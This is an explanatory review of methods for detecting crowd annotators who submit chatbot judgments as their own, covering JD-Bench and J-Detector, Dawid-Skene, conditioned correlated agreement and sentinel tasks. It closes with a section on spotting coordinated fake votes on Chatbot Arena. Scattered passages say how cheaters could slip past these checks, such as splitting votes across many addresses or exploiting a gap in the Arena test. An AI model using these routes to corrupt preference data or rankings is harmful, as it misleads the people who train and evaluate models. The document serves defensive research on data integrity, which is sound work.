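When an annotator writes no rationale, or one too short for a text detector, the requester still has the scores and the responses they refer to. In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether these are enough to tell a person's judgments from a language model's. In their task, judgment detection, a detector receives a group of judgments, each pairing one or more scores with the text being scored, called the candidate. The detector sees no written reasons and estimates the probability that a language model produced the group.

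A single score of 2 could come from a person or a language model. But language models have habits as judges, such as favoring long or polished answers, and they may spread their scores over the scale differently from people. A detector can therefore look for patterns in the scores themselves and in how they relate to the candidates being scored.

### JD-Bench

Li and colleagues built their benchmark, JD-Bench, from four datasets of human judgments:

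- HelpSteer2, in which annotators rated chatbot responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity;
- HelpSteer3-Preference, with its single score from −3 to 3 for a pair of responses;
- peer reviews from NeurIPS, an AI conference, with five ratings each, including the reviewer's confidence in the review;
- ANTIQUE, in which crowdworkers judged how relevant several answers were to a question.

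HelpSteer3-Preference is the closest of these to the data that requesters use for reward models.

The researchers then had 20 language models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-5-mini, make the same kinds of judgments. The benchmark's totals are consistent with an equal number of judgments from each source. HelpSteer2's 62,961 training judgments, for example, would divide into about 3,000 from each model and 3,000 from people. If so, a test of people against one model would be balanced, and a detector that flagged every group would have an F1 of 66.7%. An F1 near that figure is therefore not evidence that a detector can tell the two apart.

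### How J-Detector works

The researchers' own detector, J-Detector, turns each judgment into a list of numbers. The list contains the submitted scores and about two dozen measures of the language in the response being judged, such as word count, variety of vocabulary, readability, and the frequency of hedges like "may" and "possibly". When the judge compared two responses, J-Detector also calculates the difference between them on each measure.

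A small open model, Qwen3-8B, then rates the candidate on the qualities the judge was asked about. For some datasets it also rates style, wording and format. These ratings condense a long response into a few numbers. Because language models share some biases, a submitted score that closely follows Qwen's ratings is also slight evidence that a language model produced it.

A tree-based classifier learns which combinations of these numbers are typical of people and which are typical of models. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of many decision trees. A tree might check whether the second response is at least 150 words longer than the first, and then whether the judge scored it 2 or higher. If length raises the model's scores more than it raises people's, a judgment that meets both conditions is more likely to be the model's.

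J-Detector classifies a group of judgments by adding up their log-odds, which is equivalent to multiplying their odds. Suppose the classifier gives four judgments probabilities of 60%, 75%, 40% and 60% of coming from a language model. The odds are 1.5, 3, 2/3 and 1.5, and their product is 4.5, or a probability of 82%. This method is correct if the judgments are independent pieces of evidence and if people and models are equally common.

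### Results on groups of four

The main test used groups of four judgments. The table compares J-Detector's random forest with RoBERTa, a text classifier that received only the scores, written as text.

| Dataset | RoBERTa: F1 | RoBERTa: AUROC | J-Detector: F1 | J-Detector: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 98.1% | 0.996 | 99.5% | 1.000 |
| NeurIPS reviews | 96.2% | 0.994 | 97.0% | 0.997 |
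| ANTIQUE | 30.0% | 0.568 | 82.6% | 0.906 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 50.9% | 0.645 | 74.0% | 0.770 |

With five ratings per judgment, the scores alone were enough for nearly perfect detection. RoBERTa did much worse on the other two datasets, even when given the candidates' text. J-Detector's measures of the candidates improved detection, though its 74.0% on HelpSteer3-Preference is the best of three attempts. Two other tree-based classifiers reached about 68% on that dataset. Qwen3-8B performed at chance on every dataset when asked directly whether a person or a model had made the judgments.

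A detector with an AUROC of 0.770 does better than chance, but its flags are a weak basis for an accusation. If its scores for human and machine groups follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 27% of machine groups at a 5% false positive rate, or 10% at a 1% rate. SPABD caught survey agents at about the same rate as this detector would catch machine groups at the 5% setting. At that setting, if a tenth of the groups were fabricated, most flags would again be mistakes.

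Scores can still add to the evidence from text. On NeurIPS reviews, with only 60 training examples, a text detector scored 67.2% and J-Detector 64.4%, but the two together scored 74.6%. When the researchers hid the text of 15% of the reviews, combining the detectors raised the score from 90.5% with text alone to 99.3%. A requester who collects both labels and rationales could also learn from disagreements between the detectors, since a machine-like rationale with a human-looking score may come from someone who made a judgment and had a chatbot explain it.

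### Group size, number of scores and rating scale

Larger groups of judgments are much easier to detect. On HelpSteer3-Preference, Li and colleagues measured an F1 of 63.9% for a single judgment and 85.0% for groups of 16. Each judgment adds a little evidence, so quadrupling the group size doubles the average gap between human and machine totals relative to the random scatter. Applying this scaling to the bell curves above for groups of four gives a predicted F1 of about 60% for one judgment and 85% for 16, close to the measured values.

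The close match suggests that judgments within a benchmark group behave like independent evidence, but a real annotator's judgments probably would not. Wang and colleagues released an overall score for each comparison in HelpSteer3-Preference, averaged from three people's scores, and JD-Bench lists the score it uses as "Overall". If these are the same score, no human group in that part of the benchmark comes from a single annotator. Personal habits partly cancel out when a dataset averages three people's scores and a group mixes comparisons from many people. They accumulate in a single annotator's record, so an honest person who likes long, polished answers would look more like a language model with each added comparison.

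The detector's F1 also fell from 97.2% to 72.3% when it received only one of the five NeurIPS ratings. Several ratings together show how a judge relates one quality to another. In the human ratings analyzed in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness but only 0.06 with verbosity. A model that gave high verbosity scores to the answers it rated most helpful would break this pattern, even if each score looked reasonable on its own.

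A language model's judgments are harder to recognise on a coarser rating scale. Li and colleagues merged the three levels on each side of HelpSteer3-Preference's scale, leaving only the winner or a tie. F1 fell from 72.9% to 57.7%, below the 63.9% for a single judgment on the full scale.

They summarize all these effects in a theoretical formula:

detectability = 1 − exp(−β × m × d × log S × Δ²)

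Here m is the group size, d the number of scores per judgment, and S the number of levels on the scale. Δ is the total variation distance between human and machine judgments, the same measure that sets the limit on text detectors. The constant β depends on the dataset and the model. The formula is more useful for predicting the direction of each effect than its size. Going from seven levels to three reduces log S from 1.95 to 1.10, which should do no more harm than shrinking a group from four judgments to about 2.3. The measured loss was much larger, probably because merging levels also reduces Δ. People and models often agree on which response is better but differ more in how strongly they prefer it. The formula also treats five ratings as independent evidence, but ratings of helpfulness and correctness are clearly not independent.

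Requesters commonly reduce graded preferences to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so checks for machine judgments should come before that step. The same result suggests that an annotator could easily evade detection by letting a chatbot pick the winner and deciding the strength of the preference themselves.

### Whether the comparison is fair

In JD-Bench, the models rated HelpSteer2 responses with less guidance than the human annotators had. Their prompt names the five qualities and the range from 0 to 4 but defines neither the qualities nor the levels. The human annotators had detailed guidelines, which Nvidia and its vendor kept clarifying, for example on whether coherence should take earlier turns of the conversation into account. These clarifications and stricter quality control raised agreement on helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706 on weighted Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects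 for chance and penalizes large disagreements most. Some of the nearly perfect detection on HelpSteer2 may therefore reflect different instructions. An annotator who cheats can paste the project's guidelines into the chatbot, which might make the chatbot's scores look more human. Instructions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since detection on the NeurIPS reviews fell sharply when the detector had only one of the five ratings, although the prompt had not changed.

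Another mismatch in HelpSteer3-Preference is that the models could choose 0 but the human annotators could not. If JD-Bench used individual human scores, any 0 must have come from a model. This probably did not affect the results much, because detection became poor when the researchers merged the other levels, even though 0 remained separate.

Quality control also changed the human half of the data. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues, together with their vendor, excluded about half of all annotations, including those of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. A requester would want to run a detector on raw submissions, which include the careless and eccentric work that such filters remove. JD-Bench therefore cannot show how often J-Detector would mistake that work for a language model's.

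The benchmark also relies on the assumption that people made all the judgments labelled human. This is safest for ANTIQUE, which appeared in 2020. The HelpSteer3-Preference project began annotation around August 2024, when its ban on language-model tools would have been easy to break. For the NeurIPS reviews, Li and colleagues note that reviewers at leading AI conferences increasingly use language models. Any hidden machine judgments would be mislabelled as human in the training data, and the test would count correct detections of them as errors, so the true accuracy on HelpSteer3-Preference could be somewhat higher than the published figure.

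The AUROC of 1.000 on HelpSteer2 shows that hardly any group of ratings labelled human resembled the judge models' ratings under JD-Bench's prompt. It does not prove that those ratings all came from people, because annotators who used another model, or gave a model the proper guidelines, could have gone unnoticed.

### Mixed and unseen judges

Li and colleagues test mixtures of judge models separately, as a harder case, so each detector in the main experiments was apparently tested on one model at a time. They drew two, three, five or ten models at random and combined their judgments. On HelpSteer2, F1 fell from 99.8% to 66.9%, about what a detector would get by flagging everything in a balanced test. The NeurIPS results fell much less, perhaps because the models share stronger biases when they review papers.

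*Evaluative Fingerprints* (Nasser, 2026) offers a plausible explanation for the drop. Nine language models each scored the same 120 items three times. They hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.042), but each was consistent with itself. A classifier identified the model behind a set of scores 77.1% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. If judge models differ this much, a detector for ten of them must learn ten patterns, which together may cover much of the range of people's scores.

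Versions of one company's model can also differ. Nasser's classifier distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-5.2 with 99.6% accuracy. A requester who trains a detector on one version cannot assume it will recognize the next.

The mixed test does not measure this risk, because the same models supplied the training and test judgments. No published study appears to have tested J-Detector on a judge that was absent from its training data, as researchers routinely do with text detectors. A later survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), describes J-Detector as reliable across several datasets, but it relies on the original results. A requester could run this test by having several chatbots judge its own comparisons under its guidelines, then leaving each chatbot in turn out of the training data and testing the detector on that chatbot's judgments.

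### When people and models judge alike

Of the 20 models, commercial ones such as GPT-5-mini and Claude 3 Haiku were generally harder to detect than open ones. Larger models were harder to detect than smaller ones from the same family, as were models built for reasoning or judging compared with standard ones. Detectability fell as a model's rating on Arena rose, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that models closer to human preferences also judge more like people. The link is indirect, because Arena's voters rate a model's answers, not its judgments. The newest judges in the benchmark date from 2025, and annotators can now use stronger ones, so the published figures may overstate how well detection works today.

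More recent evidence suggests that models and careful people have become hard to tell apart on some tasks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) used yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text is about fiscal policy. The three researchers, 13 language models and 165 crowdworkers all followed the same written rules. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most with one another, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven, the researchers' alpha fell to 0.28 and the models' to between 0.29 and 0.44.

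People and models also struggled with the same texts. In the studies with higher agreement, models matched a researcher's label about 89% of the time when the other two researchers agreed, and 66% of the time when they did not. Crowdworkers found these texts difficult too, but agreed with the researchers less than the models did. A detector that learned what typical crowdworkers do could therefore mistake the most attentive annotators for language models.

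A model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still be distinguishable from them. Suppose that in a set of close comparisons, each person independently chooses the longer response half the time. Any two people then agree on about 50% of the comparisons. A model that chooses the longer response 80% of the time also agrees with any one person about 50% of the time. Over 100 comparisons, though, the model picks the longer response about 80 times, while a person picks it about 50 times, give or take five.

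The same limitation applies to the "Statistical Turing Test" in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*. A language model passed the test on film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on fact-checking (p = 0.155). Passing means that replacing a human rater with the model leaves the group's alpha almost unchanged, but a detector like J-Detector could still find a pattern in the films that the model rates highly. A model can also fail because there is too little data to establish equivalence, so failing doesn't prove that it judges differently.

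As the remaining differences shrink, detection from scores needs more data. In the formula above, halving Δ quadruples the number of judgments a requester needs for the same detectability. If Δ reached zero, the requester could not identify the source of the scores, however many there were, and would have to rely on other evidence, such as a record of how the annotator worked.

At that point, each machine label, taken on its own, would also be as useful for training as a human one. But if many annotators consulted the same chatbot, their labels would share its mistakes, and the requester could detect this only by comparing annotators with one another.

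## Theory and simulation: finding copied labels from agreement between annotators

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a method for judging annotators without an answer key. It was designed to estimate how often each person who fills in a patient's record makes mistakes when nobody knows the correct entries. The model gives each annotator a table of error rates, which lists how likely they are to give each answer for each possible truth. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm fills in these tables by alternating between two steps until the estimates settle. It infers the answer to each question from the votes, giving more weight to annotators who currently look reliable, and then updates each annotator's error rates by comparing their votes with the inferred answers.

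### Why copied answers mislead the Dawid-Skene model

In the model, annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose three annotators are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and two say A while one says B. Each vote multiplies the odds of its answer by four, so the odds for A are 4 × 4 / 4, or four to one. But if the two A votes both came from the same chatbot, they amount to one vote, and the odds are even.

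A group of copiers can also make honest annotators look inaccurate. Suppose six honest annotators and four annotators who copy the same chatbot answer the same questions, and the chatbot and each honest annotator are right 70% of the time. If EM starts from the majority vote and breaks ties at random, each copier matches the majority on about 92% of questions and each honest annotator on about 65%, because the copiers cast four identical votes on every question. After this first round, the algorithm gives the copiers so much weight that their answer wins even when all six honest annotators disagree with it. It eventually takes the chatbot's answers as the truth and rates the copiers as 100% accurate and the honest annotators as 58% accurate.

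Adding annotators doesn't necessarily fix the errors that come from assuming they vote independently. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs cases in which every judge is right more often than not, yet a method that assumes independence keeps getting a fixed share of questions wrong however many judges vote. The paper's alternative adds a term for each pair of judges that captures how often the two vote together. It did better than the classical methods on three real datasets with six language models as judges. The method is meant to produce more accurate labels and doesn't identify copiers. Two annotators may vote together because they use the same chatbot or because both are careful and see the same flaw.

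Copiers who use different chatbots can still mislead the model. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten openly declared model judges choose between pairs of responses with trusted labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. They convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average error correlation. Ten judges with ρ = 0.21 give about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of the items.

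Those ten judges were small open models. On one of the datasets, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91 to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. That correlation implies that when one of these models is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. Frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as different Gemini models did. Three annotators who secretly use chatbots from three different companies may therefore appear to have reached the same verdict independently.

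### Peer prediction and correlated agreement

Peer prediction scores annotators by how their answers relate statistically to other annotators' answers, so it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It was originally meant for setting payments. In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed paying people according to how well their reports predict the report of a randomly chosen peer. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that honesty pays best if everyone else is honest, but that people can earn at least as much under other arrangements in which nobody does the work.

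The simplest version, output agreement, pays people for matching a peer, so it can pay more for giving every item the same label than for labeling honestly. Suppose honest annotators each call 5% of comments toxic, and any two of them both do so on 2%. Two honest annotators then agree on 94% of comments, while someone who marks everything "not toxic" without reading agrees with each of them on 95%.

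*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) corrects for this with a score called correlated agreement, which is the rate at which two annotators agree on the same question minus the rate at which their answers to different questions match. In the toxicity example, honest annotators agree 94% of the time on the same comment and 90.5% of the time across different comments, so they score 0.94 − 0.905 = 0.035. The annotator who always answers "not toxic" agrees 95% of the time in both cases and scores 0.

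With more than two possible answers, "agreement" needs a broader meaning. Two answers agree if they occur together on the same question more often than they would by chance. "A clearly better" and "A slightly better" would probably agree. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no set of strategies pays more in equilibrium than honest reporting, and that honesty pays strictly more than any strategy that skips the work. Other strategies may still tie with honesty. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honest reporting is strictly best if no two answers agree with exactly the same set of answers. If "A clearly better" and "A slightly better" agree with the same set, an annotator can report one in place of the other without losing pay.

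These guarantees assume that annotators have to look at the question to learn anything about their peers' answers. A chatbot breaks this assumption because it gives two lazy annotators matching answers that vary from question to question, as honest answers do.

### Comparing only questions that the requester's model answered alike

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, have the requester label the questions with a language model. They then calculate correlated agreement separately for each label the model gave. Among questions the model labeled A, a copier's answers hardly vary, while honest annotators disagree with the model on some questions, and tend to disagree on the same ones.

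Suppose that two honest annotators answer questions that the requester's model labeled A with these probabilities.

| | Second annotator says A | Second annotator says B |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator says A | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| First annotator says B | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Two honest annotators both say A on the same question with probability 0.55 and both say B with probability 0.15, so they agree with probability 0.70. Each says A 70% of the time, so their answers to different questions agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Their score is the difference, 0.70 − 0.58 = 0.12. A copier who always says A agrees with an honest annotator 70% of the time whether the questions are the same or different, so the score is 0.

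Ordinary correlated agreement would miss this copier. Suppose the model labels the other half of the questions B, and the honest annotators' answers to those questions follow the table with A and B swapped. Across all questions, two honest annotators agree 70% of the time on the same question and 50% on different ones, so they score 0.20. A copier paired with an honest annotator also scores 0.20, and two copiers who use the same model as the requester score 0.50.

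To decide which answers agree, Zhang and colleagues calculate a quantity called delta for each pair of answers h and l and each model label k:

Δ(h, l, k) = P(Xᵢ = h, Xⱼ = l | Z = k) − P(Xᵢ = h | Z = k) × P(Xⱼ = l | Z = k)

Xᵢ and Xⱼ are two annotators' answers to the same question, and Z is the label from the requester's model. If delta is positive, the pair counts as agreement and scores 1; otherwise it scores 0. In the example, delta is 0.55 − 0.49 = 0.06 when both say A, 0.15 − 0.09 = 0.06 when both say B, and 0.15 − 0.21 = −0.06 when they disagree.

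The requester then scores an annotator as follows:

1. For each question the annotator answered, pick a random peer who also answered it. Add 1 if their answers agree.
2. Pick another question that the peer answered and that the requester's model labeled the same way. Subtract 1 if the annotator's answer to the first question agrees with the peer's answer to this one.
3. Average the results for each model label, and combine the averages in proportion to how often the model gave each label.

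The score estimates how much two annotators' answers reveal about each other beyond what the model's label already reveals. Zhang and colleagues measure this with total variation distance mutual information:

I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ | Z) = Σₖ P(Z = k) × Σₕ,ₗ |Δ(h, l, k)|

For the questions labeled A, the inner sum is 4 × 0.06 = 0.24, twice the score of 0.12. When agreement is worth 0 or 1, the score adds up only the positive deltas. Because the deltas sum to zero, the positive ones make up half of the total absolute value. The paper omits this factor of one half and equates the score with the full sum, but a constant factor doesn't change the ranking of annotators.

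A low score is weak evidence of copying until an annotator has answered many questions. In this example, if the requester makes one comparison per question, chance gives a score based on 180 questions a standard deviation of about 0.05. The scores of an honest annotator and a full-time copier differ by 0.12, or about two and a half standard deviations. Someone who copies half of their answers scores 0.06 on average, only slightly more than one standard deviation below an honest annotator.

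### What the method assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees, one under much stronger assumptions than the other. The stronger assumptions are that, once the requester knows its own model's label, a copier's label adds almost no information about the truth, and two copiers' labels are almost unrelated. Under these assumptions, no way of using a chatbot can beat honest work by more than a small margin.

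The weaker assumption is that, once the requester's label is known, two honest annotators' answers reveal more about each other than the answers of two copiers, or of a copier and an honest annotator. This is enough if cheaters use what the researchers call naive strategies, where on each question they either report an honest judgment or submit something unrelated to it, such as a guess or a chatbot's answer.

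To test these assumptions, the researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models label real datasets three times each. One label stood in for the output of the requester's model, and the other two stood in for copiers' answers. Two of the original human labels served as the honest answers.

The strong assumptions failed on preference data because they require the information shared by two copiers to be close to zero, and it was 0.23 to 0.26 when one model produced all three labels. For two people, given the same models' labels, it was 0.23 to 0.29. A single answer from the requester's model evidently doesn't capture everything that two other answers from that model have in common, perhaps partly because it doesn't show how strongly the model leans toward its verdict on that question.

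When the requester and the copiers used the same model, the weaker assumption held in all the datasets except for GPT-4 on preference data, where two copiers shared 0.256 and two people shared only 0.225. The method can still work in this case if copiers are a minority, because their scores come mostly from comparisons with honest annotators. If a copier and an honest annotator shared 0.10, for example, copiers would outscore honest annotators once they made up about 44% of the workforce. The method could therefore flag the honest annotators in a workforce like the Mechanical Turk sample in which Xu and Malkin's rules flagged 83.7% of participants.

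### The preference experiment

The preference dataset contains 10,461 comparisons between two chatbot answers, rated on a five-point scale. Two ordinary annotators and two experts, all recruited through Prolific, judged each comparison, and each person judged about 180. Zhang and colleagues treated all of these people as honest and replaced some of them with simulated cheaters:

- LLM cheaters, who submitted a language model's label for every comparison;
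- random cheaters, who drew labels at random in the proportions found in the dataset;
- biased cheaters, who gave the most common label 90% of the time and otherwise guessed.

Each group's share of the annotators varied from trial to trial, between 0 and 20%. When GPT-4 produced both the LLM cheaters' labels and the requester's labels, the conditioned method separated cheaters from the original annotators with an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for four other methods. The 10th-percentile AUROC across trials was 0.77 for the conditioned method and 0.40 to 0.45 for the others, which is worse than guessing.

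These figures cover all three kinds of cheater, so they don't separately measure how well the method finds chatbot users. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.85 means catching about 43% of cheaters at a 5% false positive rate. With 100 cheaters among 1,000 annotators, roughly half of those flagged would be honest.

Results depended heavily on which model the LLM cheaters copied. The table gives the average AUROC on the preference data, with the 10th percentile across trials in brackets. In each row, the requester used the same model as the cheaters.

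| Model the cheaters copied | Dawid-Skene | Correlated agreement | Conditioned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.96 (0.91) | 0.86 (0.69) | 0.91 (0.83) |
| Mistral | 0.94 (0.87) | 0.89 (0.75) | 0.93 (0.88) |
| Gemma | 0.92 (0.85) | 0.87 (0.73) | 0.92 (0.86) |
| Phi | 0.97 (0.94) | 0.82 (0.63) | 0.93 (0.88) |

The 1979 method did at least as well as the conditioned version for every model except GPT-4. Weaker models probably agree less with people, so annotators who copy them look like poor annotators. Before conditioning, GPT-4's labels shared more information with an expert's labels than another expert's labels did. Today's annotators can use models much stronger than GPT-4, so the GPT-4 result is probably the best guide to current work, though nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models.

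Dawid and Skene's method also does well when there are few LLM cheaters, or when most cheaters are random or biased. Requesters rarely know which kind of cheater they face, and the main advantage of the conditioned version of correlated agreement is that it never did very badly. Its average advantage over the ordinary version can be small, and was only 0.01 to 0.02 on yes-or-no labels for hateful, offensive and toxic comments with GPT-4 cheaters.

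The requester doesn't have to label every question. When 15% of the workers were LLM cheaters, labeling half of the questions was enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one combination of dataset and model, and labeling 20% of them was sometimes enough.

The test results are less certain for the honest annotators than for the cheaters. Some real annotators scored below the average cheater, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may have cheated or received unusually hard comparisons.

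Zhang and colleagues also sketch a version for written answers, which a requester might adapt to rationales. They had GPT-4 turn peer reviews of AI conference papers into lists of 19 numbers, each recording whether the review praised, criticized or ignored some aspect of the paper. The method removes whatever a review shares with one that the requester's model wrote, then compares the rest with other reviewers' lists. This worked better than comparing the lists directly, but the theoretical guarantees don't apply to this version.

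### When the requester guesses the wrong model

Conditioning works less well when the requester uses a different model from the copier. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the copier's labels in that case often shared much more information with people's labels than random answers did, so a copier could still get a respectable score.

The proposed remedy is to calculate the score once for each model that cheaters might use and keep the lowest result. An honest annotator should do reasonably well whichever model the requester conditions on, while a copier should do badly on at least one. In a test where cheaters chose between two models at random and the requester had labels from both, this was again the most consistent method. The test didn't include cheaters who used a model the requester had no labels from. Taking the minimum of several noisy scores also lowers honest annotators' results, so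 the requester has to set a new threshold whenever it adds a model.

Zhang and colleagues are less worried about cheaters who all use different models, because Dawid and Skene's method should flag them as outliers. That expectation was reasonable for the models they tested, but Hossain and colleagues' results make it doubtful for current ones. If chatbots from different companies make the same mistakes, cheaters who use them will agree with one another and may not stand out. This similarity could also help the requester, since its own model would be a better substitute for the one a cheater used. No one has measured either effect on annotators' work.

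### Honest minorities

A careful annotator with unusual tastes can score as badly as a copier. Suppose that 10% of annotators prefer short answers and that, among questions with the same model label, their judgments are unrelated to everyone else's. If two people with the same taste score 0.12 when paired, a member of the minority averages 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.012 over random peers, and a member of the majority averages 0.108. A copier scores 0, so the minority member's score is much closer to a copier's than to a majority member's.

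The method cannot avoid this problem because it assumes that all annotators are alike. It pools everyone's answers to estimate delta and treats each question as having one underlying truth. That is reasonable when an answer contains a factual error, but less so when the choice depends on tone or length. A requester who removes everyone with a low score may therefore remove the people whose preferences are least represented in the reward model's training data.

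The requester can reduce the risk by also checking how often a low-scoring annotator matches its own model. A copier who uses a similar model should match it on most questions, while an honest person with unusual tastes has no reason to. J-Detector, which looks for a model's habits in the scores themselves, could provide another check. Scoring annotators against each peer separately would also help, because members of a minority should agree with one another even after conditioning. But this works only if each pair shares enough questions, and members of a small minority may rarely judge the same ones.

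### Blending one's own view with a model's

Annotators may also read both responses, form an opinion, and then let a chatbot influence their final answer. The weaker guarantee doesn't cover this strategy, and Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which it does better than answering honestly.

Suppose two honest annotators answer 0 or 1 to each question. Both say 0 on 20% of questions and both say 1 on 70%. On the remaining 10%, the first says 1 and the second says 0. They agree on 90% of questions and would agree on 62% by chance, so their score, the difference between the two, is 0.28. Now suppose each annotator also consults a chatbot and reports 0 only if both their own judgment and the chatbot's answer are 0. If the chatbot says 0 where both annotators judged 0, and 1 where their judgments differed, their reports agree on every question. They would agree on 68% by chance, so their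 score rises to 0.32.

Zhang and colleagues consider such strategies impractical, since a lazy annotator gains little from a method that requires doing the work first. But even an annotator who is neither lazy nor calculating may give blended answers if they see a chatbot's verdict before deciding and defer to it in close cases. Whether this counts as fabrication depends on the project's rules and on how much judgment the annotator still exercises, and agreement scores can't measure either.

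### Paying for effort

A requester can also try to discourage copying. Peer-prediction scores were designed as payments, so an annotator who knows that copied answers earn almost nothing has a reason to read the responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes related work on annotators who misreport their preferences to steer the trained model. In that work, rules that remove the incentive to misreport can make the final model worse.

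Paying annotators for accuracy becomes expensive as AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies annotators who receive a suggested label from an AI and decide how carefully to check it. Suppose that checking takes effort worth ten cents to the annotator and always reveals a mistake, and that the requester pays only for correct labels. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the requester must pay at least 50 cents per correct label to make checking worthwhile. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the minimum is $10.

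Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the payment needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Their result covers random spot checks, test questions with known answers, and pay for agreeing with other annotators.

Conditioned correlated agreement has a similar weakness, because it rewards what people add to the model's label. Suppose two honest annotators both accept the model's A on 98.5% of questions, and each of the other three outcomes occurs on 0.5%. Their score falls from 0.12 in the earlier example to about 0.01, which would earn them very little and barely distinguish them from a copier.

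Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. The requester makes the AI give a wrong suggestion on a small random share of tasks, called sentinel tasks, and pays a bonus to annotators who correct it. With sentinels on 5% of tasks, a $2 bonus makes checking worth ten cents per task, however accurate the AI is otherwise. The errors have to look natural, or annotators will check only the suggestions that look suspicious. One way is to reuse mistakes that the AI made earlier and people corrected.

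In simulations based on an election survey and protein data, combining sentinel tasks with a better choice of which items to label cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% for the survey and 70% for the protein data. The simulated annotators maximized income minus effort. Real annotators may not know how often sentinels appear, or may care more about keeping their account than about a bonus.

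The scheme also assumes that the requester controls the AI, which isn't true when annotators secretly use their own chatbots. Yin and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that the AI is known to get wrong, though this makes the collected data less representative. A comparison that misleads one leading chatbot will often mislead the others, so the requester could use such comparisons both to reward careful work and to look for annotators who repeatedly choose the chatbots' wrong answer. This works only when one response is clearly better for a reason that people can verify, such as a factual error or a bug in the other response, and not when the choice depends on taste.

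## Simulated attacks on public voting sites: detecting coordinated votes

Agreement scores only work if several annotators judge the same comparison. On a public voting site, each visitor writes a prompt and gets answers that usually nobody else will judge. The site can still compare a visitor's votes with other people's on the same pair of models, and look for accounts that act together.

Most research on this problem uses Chatbot Arena (now Arena). Its anonymous votes determine a public ranking that AI companies cite when they promote their models, which creates a clear motive to cheat. The site has released many of its votes, and *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* notes that developers use them to train and evaluate reward models. False votes that the site misses can therefore end up in preference data. In general, an attacker learns to recognize models by their answers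 and then casts whichever votes help the target model's rating.

Nearly all the attack votes in these studies are simulated. The researchers added them to copies of the real voting record, so the public ranking was never at risk. They had to assume that the real votes were honest, which nobody has verified.

### The site's test for anomalous voters

*Chatbot Arena* describes a test that treats each network address as one voter. It codes a vote as 1 if the second model in the pair won and 0 if the first did, and gives the vote a p-value based on past votes for the same pair:

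p = (1 + number of past votes at least as high as this one) / (1 + number of past votes)

If 199 people have voted on a pair and 39 of them chose the second model, a new vote for that model has p = 40/200 = 0.2. This isn't suspicious by itself. When the researchers had experts judge some of the site's comparisons, ordinary voters disagreed with the experts on 17 to 27% of those comparisons.

Fisher's method combines the p-values of an account's votes into one total:

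M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ)

Here j is the number of votes. If the account votes like everyone else, M should exceed the 5% threshold of a chi-squared distribution with 2j degrees of freedom at most about 5% of the time. If every vote from an account has p = 0.2, each adds 3.22 to M.

| Votes | Total | 5% threshold | 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.7 | 12.6 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 16.1 | 18.3 | 21.2 |
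| 10 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 15 | 48.3 | 43.8 | 48.0 |

Five such votes are not enough to flag the account at the 5% level, but ten are. The site's stricter version checks each account at five randomly chosen points in its first 100 votes, so that attackers can't time their behavior around the checks, and divides the allowed error rate among the five checks. With an overall rate of 10%, each check uses the 2% threshold, which this account wouldn't cross until its 15th vote.

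Most accounts cast too few votes for the test to judge them reliably. By January 2024, the site had collected about 243,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of 2.7 each. An account with three votes crosses the 2% threshold only if its votes have a typical p of about 0.08 or less. An attacker who wants to cast 900 votes can send three from each of 300 addresses, and the test will rarely have enough evidence to flag any of them.

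In the published formula, votes for the first model in a pair also add nothing to the total. Such a vote is coded as 0, and every past vote is at least that high, so p is always 1. Which model counts as first depends on how the site numbers them. The test would therefore miss a campaign for a model that comes first in all its pairs, unless the site also ran the test with the order reversed.

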